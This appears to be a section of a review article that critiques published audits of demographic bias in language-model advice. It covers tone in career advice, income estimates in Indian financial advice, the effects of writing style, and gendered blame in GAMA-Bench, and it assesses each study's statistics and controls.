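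Weighting is still reasonable, and Mekky and colleagues state that the weights are value judgments that users should adjust. A more serious problem for free-text advice is that they classify general chatbots as mild. People ask the same chatbot for a limerick and for advice about chest pain, so the product's category doesn't reliably show how much is at stake. An auditor can instead set the weight, or the equivalence margin, for each scenario, tolerating almost no missing medical warnings but larger differences in the tone of a limerick.

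## What audits of free-text answers have found

Published audits of free-text answers report differences between demographic groups in tone, projected income, vocabulary and blame. Some of these differences are too large and consistent to be due to chance, and others depend on a few dozen words.

### Tone in career advice

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues put each of their eight identity sentences before each of 30 requests for career advice, and collected one answer to each combination from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 70B, for a total of 480. They fixed the format and asked for 120–150 words so that length would not distort the comparison. They scored sentiment with a program called VADER and counted polite expressions, discouraging words and hedging words such as "might". Neither model refused any request.

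One audit's main finding is that GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older women born in the United States. Among US-born users, the answers to younger men appear to contain 22 hedging words in total and the answers to older women 12, over 30 answers each. The researchers describe a rate per 100 words, but all their averages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests counts per answer. The difference had a Cohen's d of 0.50 and a p-value of 0.012. But the researchers compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures in two models, which makes 224 tests, and about 11 of those would be significant by chance alone. They did not correct for this, and they call the results exploratory.

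With the identities pooled and the averages read the same way, GPT-4 used 81 hedging words with younger users and 57 with older ones. If every hedge were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Llama used 38 with younger users and 37 with older ones. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was more tentative with younger professionals, and no evidence that Llama was.

Abeliuk and colleagues wrote 27 requests in Spanish, each opening with "My name is", and sent them under 138 Chilean names to GPT-4o mini, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3.6-27B, collecting about 3,700 answers per model. Most differences by gender and social class were small and not significant. The exception was class in employment advice, where GPT-4o mini's answers were more positive toward high-status names (d = 0.48) and a judge model rated them slightly more helpful (d = 0.26). Low-status names got more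 hedges, but also more "boosters" such as "definitely". Abeliuk and colleagues call this tone patronizing, which seems doubtful because hedges and boosters have opposite effects on how certain advice sounds.

Of the other two models, Qwen-2.5 was more positive toward low-status names (d = 0.37), and Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in sentiment, hedges or boosters.

The class comparison also used only four first names, one for each combination of gender and class (such as Nayareth for a low-status woman), with 59 surnames. About 30 answers to each request therefore share a first name. If those answers had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be about 9.6, and even the largest gap would no longer be significant. Most of the low-status surnames were Mapuche (an Indigenous people) or Eastern European, so the comparison can't separate the effect of class from that of ethnicity.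 The evidence for the helpfulness gap is weaker still, because the judge's helpfulness scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with human ratings. Those ratings covered only GPT-4o mini, and four of the five raters were study authors.

### Money in financial advice

Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, one for each prompt, in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*. The prompts described invented people in India by gender, age, education and employment. Some also included one of 777 districts, and others included a caste category. GPT-4o gave each person financial advice and estimated their wealth, savings and monthly income before and after following the advice.

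For profiles without district or caste, the model's estimate of total resources before the advice was 60.1% higher for men on average. The median was only 8% higher for men, because a minority of very rich profiles pulled up the averages. At ages 18, 25 and 30, the estimates were slightly higher for women, but not significantly. At 70, they were 362,000 rupees higher for men. The 70-year-olds made up one thirteenth of the profiles but contributed more than a quarter of the average gap.

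Mahajan reports that naming a district in the prompt cut the gender gap from 60.1% to 2.5% and concludes that the model relies more on gender when it lacks geographic information. But all the profiles with districts were 25 years old. Comparing them only with 25-year-olds whose prompts named no district removes the apparent effect.

| Gap in total resources, men relative to women | Before advice | After advice |
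|---|---|---|
| No district, all ages | +60.1% | +46.8% |
| No district, age 25 | −3.6% | +3.6% |
| District given, age 25 | +2.5% | +7.9% |

The fall therefore comes from leaving out older people, and the table gives no sign that the district itself reduced the gap.

The difference in projected monthly income is more reliable. After the advice, men's projected income was 10–17% higher than women's at ages 18, 25 and 30, and 19% higher in the district profiles. Born and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues similarly found lower salary recommendations for women. However, these figures are forecasts rather than recommendations, and a lower forecast for a woman may be accurate if women in India earn less than similar men. Mahajan uses the higher estimates for men both as a sign that the figures are realistic and as evidence of bias.

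In the advice itself, the largest difference was by caste. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes in 34% of answers to people in the General category, 71% to members of Scheduled Castes and 74% to members of Scheduled Tribes. With 1,404 answers per category, the difference is too large to be due to chance. Mentioning schemes more often to the latter two groups may be good advice, because some Indian schemes are specifically for them.

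Differences by gender were smaller. In the district profiles, 43% of answers to men and 34% of answers to women contained words from a list of risky assets, and the share was also higher for men in the other two sets. But the list includes "options", which also matches phrases such as "low-risk investment options", so these shares don't reliably measure how much risk the model recommended.

Mahajan also had a judge model compare matched answers to men and women. For profiles without district or caste, it labeled more than 96% of pairs as biased. Human reviewers checked 200 of the judge's assessments and agreed with 97% of them. This agreement is weak support for the judge's accuracy, because a judge that called every pair biased could score about as well. The audit also lacks a control in which the judge compares paired answers to the same profile, which would show how often it mistakes sampling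 variation for bias. At least one of the examples is also unconvincing. To illustrate that men get more return-oriented banking advice, Mahajan quotes an answer telling a man to open a recurring deposit and one telling a woman to use a liquid mutual fund.

### The style of the request

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, changed how a request was written instead of saying who wrote it. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version contained features that linguists have found more often in women's writing: hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" instead of "I". In the other, GPT-4 removed these features. They gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all of which are now old.

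The woman-associated style generally drew simpler answers, with shorter words and a lower reading level, and GPT-4's answers were also less formal. Many of the differences for emails and job applications had p-values below 0.001. The results for resignation letters were weaker, as one would expect with only 27 requests. Shorter answers were a less consistent result, and one measure went the other way. GPT-4's emails in response to the woman-associated style had a higher ratio of different words to total words, which Van Koevering and Field count as greater sophistication. (Shorter texts also tend to score higher on that ratio.)

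A model might copy the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field tested this by predicting each property of GPT-4's answers from the same property of the prompts. The prompts explained at most 34% of the variation, which doesn't rule out simple copying, although they conclude that it does. Most of the variation between answers comes from the task, so copying could explain little of it and still account for the whole gap between the two styles. In a more relevant check, they tested whether hedges and similar features carried over into the answers, and found that these accounted for only part of a few of the differences.

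The difference may also come from how the answers open. In the paper's example, the direct request was "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team", and the answer began with the email. The other version began "Let's compose an email together", and the answer first offered to help and proposed a basic structure. If the scores included those sentences, the answer would look simpler and less formal even if the email was just as good.

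Human raters checked 60 rewritten requests and judged that 57 still asked for the same thing. The rewritten requests scored 3.8 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.4 for real ones. They also combined features that real users seldom use together. In one collection of real prompts, hedges had a frequency of about 5% and tag questions less than 1%.

When Van Koevering and Field signed the requests with men's or women's names instead, they found no effect. So the study is good evidence that style can change an answer, but not that the models respond to style because they infer the user's gender from it. A man who writes "let's" and "maybe" would presumably get the same reply as a woman who does.

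### Blame and sympathy

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences. Its test, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 conflicts in which the user has behaved badly, for example by reading a partner's messages or taking credit for a colleague's work. Language models wrote each scenario without mentioning gender, and other models checked it for hidden clues. A program then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Ten models each answered both versions of every scenario once, giving about 26,000 answers.

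Gemini 3 Pro, acting as judge, counted the punitive and sympathetic words in each answer, rated how serious the answer made the problem sound, and labeled whom it blamed.

| Men minus women, average of ten models | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Sympathetic words | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Seriousness (1–5) | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Share of answer spent correcting the user | +14 points | +9 points |
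| User gets all the blame | +23 points | +6 points |

In one scenario, a truck driver on a cliff road pretends to be shaking with fear so that another driver will reverse. Kimi 2.5 praised the truck driver for "a masterclass in de-escalation" when the driver was a woman, but said that "the manipulation is a problem" when the driver was a man. The averages are much stronger evidence than any single pair. Si and colleagues tested four of the measures for every model and both kinds of conflict, and all 80 differences were significant and in the same direction. They did not correct for multiple tests, but the largest p-value was 0.015, so all 80 would pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

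The prompts about intimate conflicts changed the partner's gender along with the user's. The man had a girlfriend and the woman had a boyfriend, so a model might have been harsher on the man because the victim was a woman. Prompts about same-sex couples would separate the effect of the user's gender from that of the partner's. The public conflicts changed only the user's gender, so they are better evidence about how the models treat the user. The blame gap in those conflicts was about a quarter as large.

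In the intimate conflicts, the blame gap was larger for invading a partner's privacy (26 points) than for minor violence (19 points). So the main reason for the gap can't be that a man who uses force may be more dangerous than a woman who does the same.

The judge is a more serious concern. Si and colleagues gave it the user's gender, so stereotypes could have affected its ratings. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave results in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons, but it had the same information and could have the same stereotypes. The size of the gap also depended on the judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blame gap in intimate conflicts was 21 points with one judge and 37 with the other.

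Three human annotators then compared 200 pairs of answers without seeing the prompts or the users' genders. On each measure, the judge agreed with the majority of annotators in 76–83% of pairs. The judge's errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though some answers reveal the user's gender (Kimi's reply mentions a "lady trucker"). Si and colleagues do not report the size of the gap in the annotators' own verdicts, which would have been better evidence than the agreement rates.

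Model size doesn't have a consistent effect on bias, despite the claim that larger models are more biased. Among small Qwen3 models, the blame gap in intimate conflicts grew from 3 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 26 at 8 billion, but in public conflicts it fell from 11 points to slightly below zero.

### Whether short tests predict long answers

*Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (2024) examines whether long answers reveal biases that do not appear in shorter ones. Its method, LTF-TEST, prompts a model to explain why one group is better than another in some respect, then reverses the groups and compares the two answers. The five models tested, which are now old, often favoured certain groups and were more sensitive about traditionally disadvantaged ones.

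Reversing the groups in a question is a good way to expose a double standard. But the questions are loaded, and the evidence for the two claims may differ, so identical answers aren't always correct. The questions are also about the groups, as are many of the SCOPE prompts, so they don't test whether a model answers people from each group differently. A model could refuse to say that men are better managers than women and still give a woman worse advice than a man about becoming a manager.

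Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether short benchmarks predict bias in longer text. They took three standard measures of gender stereotypes about occupations, all based on the next word a model predicts, and built matching measures for bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners. They call tests of this kind RUTEd, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

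Scores on the standard short tests did not correlate significantly with scores from realistic use. The model that scored as least biased on the short tests was the least biased in realistic use no more often than expected by chance. Each model is only one data point in the correlation, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate relationship. The long texts were also written about other people rather than to users from different groups. Even so, the result gives auditors no reason to trust a short benchmark as a substitute for reading long answers.

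Abeliuk and colleagues cite a study by Sorokovikova and colleagues that found bias in salary negotiation but not on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The small model that Demir and colleagues trained showed a similar difference between fixed-option tests and longer answers.

### The controls compared

The table covers the five audits in which the cue concerns the user.

| Audit | Repeated sampling | Several names | Paraphrase baseline | Correction for many tests | Validation of judge | Effect sizes |
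|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amiri-Margavi and colleagues | No | No, labels | No | No | No judge, word lists | Cohen's d |
| Abeliuk and colleagues | No | Yes, but four first names for class | No | Only for individual words | 198 answers from one model | Cohen's d |
| Mahajan | No | No, labels | No | No | 200 verdicts, no same-profile pairs | Rupees and percentages |
| Van Koevering and Field | No | Only in a side test | No, though both versions were rewrites | None reported | Main measures used formulas | Mostly direction and significance |
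| Si and colleagues | No | No, labels | No | No | Second judge, 200 pairs read blind | Gaps in original units |

Differences averaged over many scenarios can be very precise even without repeated sampling, so sampling variation does not plausibly explain the blame gap, the caste difference in government schemes or the strongest effects of style. It could explain the hedging result in career advice and many of the individual pairs that Mahajan's judge labeled biased. Similarly, false alarms could explain many of the questions that FiSCo flagged.

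Prompt sensitivity is harder to rule out, because none of the five audits measured how much a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase, changes the answers. When Yang and colleagues added that control to the MedPerturb study, they found no significant effect of gender. The same control would probably not remove the blame gap, however, because the gap had the same direction in all ten models. It is still unknown whether a name or pronoun would produce the same gap.

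The style study needs a control that varies each feature of the wording separately. An auditor could add "let's" and "we" to a request without adding hedges or expressive adjectives, or add hedges without "let's" and "we". This would show which features affect the answers and whether the effect is related to gender.

### Where the findings agree and conflict

Names generally affect answers less than demographic labels or writing style do. Van Koevering and Field found no effect of names, Abeliuk and colleagues found small effects overall, and OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in only about 0.1% of cases. The large effects came from adding the statement "I am a man" and from rewriting the whole request. Models may give names little weight, or they may treat a stated gender as relevant to the question.

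Studies using three kinds of cue have found softer or simpler answers to women. OpenAI found slightly friendlier and simpler language for women's names, the woman-associated style drew simpler prose, and GAMA-Bench found more sympathy for women. Because the studies used different cues and measures, a flaw in one can't explain the whole pattern. But in the career advice collected by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, Llama's average sentiment was higher for men (0.73) than for women (0.65).

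This softness can help or harm women. A woman who has read her boyfriend's messages gets more understanding than a man would, and perhaps less of the criticism she needs. An audit designed to find only bias against women could have missed the harsher treatment of men.

The findings about money conflict more sharply. Men got higher figures when the prompt stated the user's gender or pronouns, but women got them when Kearney and colleagues gave Llama 3 real conversations. These studies used different models as well as different cues, and the choice of model can matter a lot. In the class results, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5 favoured opposite groups on the same requests.

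Most of the models in these audits are old. Results from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 are weak evidence of how current chatbots behave. GAMA-Bench has the most recent evidence and includes three pairs of successive models.

| Blame gap, men minus women | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 26 → 22 points | 9 → 3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 21 → 22 points | 11 → 10 points |
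| Qwen3 → Qwen3.5 | 32 → 18 points | 9 → 5 points |

The gap shrank in five of the six comparisons, though only slightly in some. In intimate conflicts it was still about 20 points in all three newer models. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but the name test in its system cards does not measure blame or sympathy, so it can't show whether this gap has kept shrinking.
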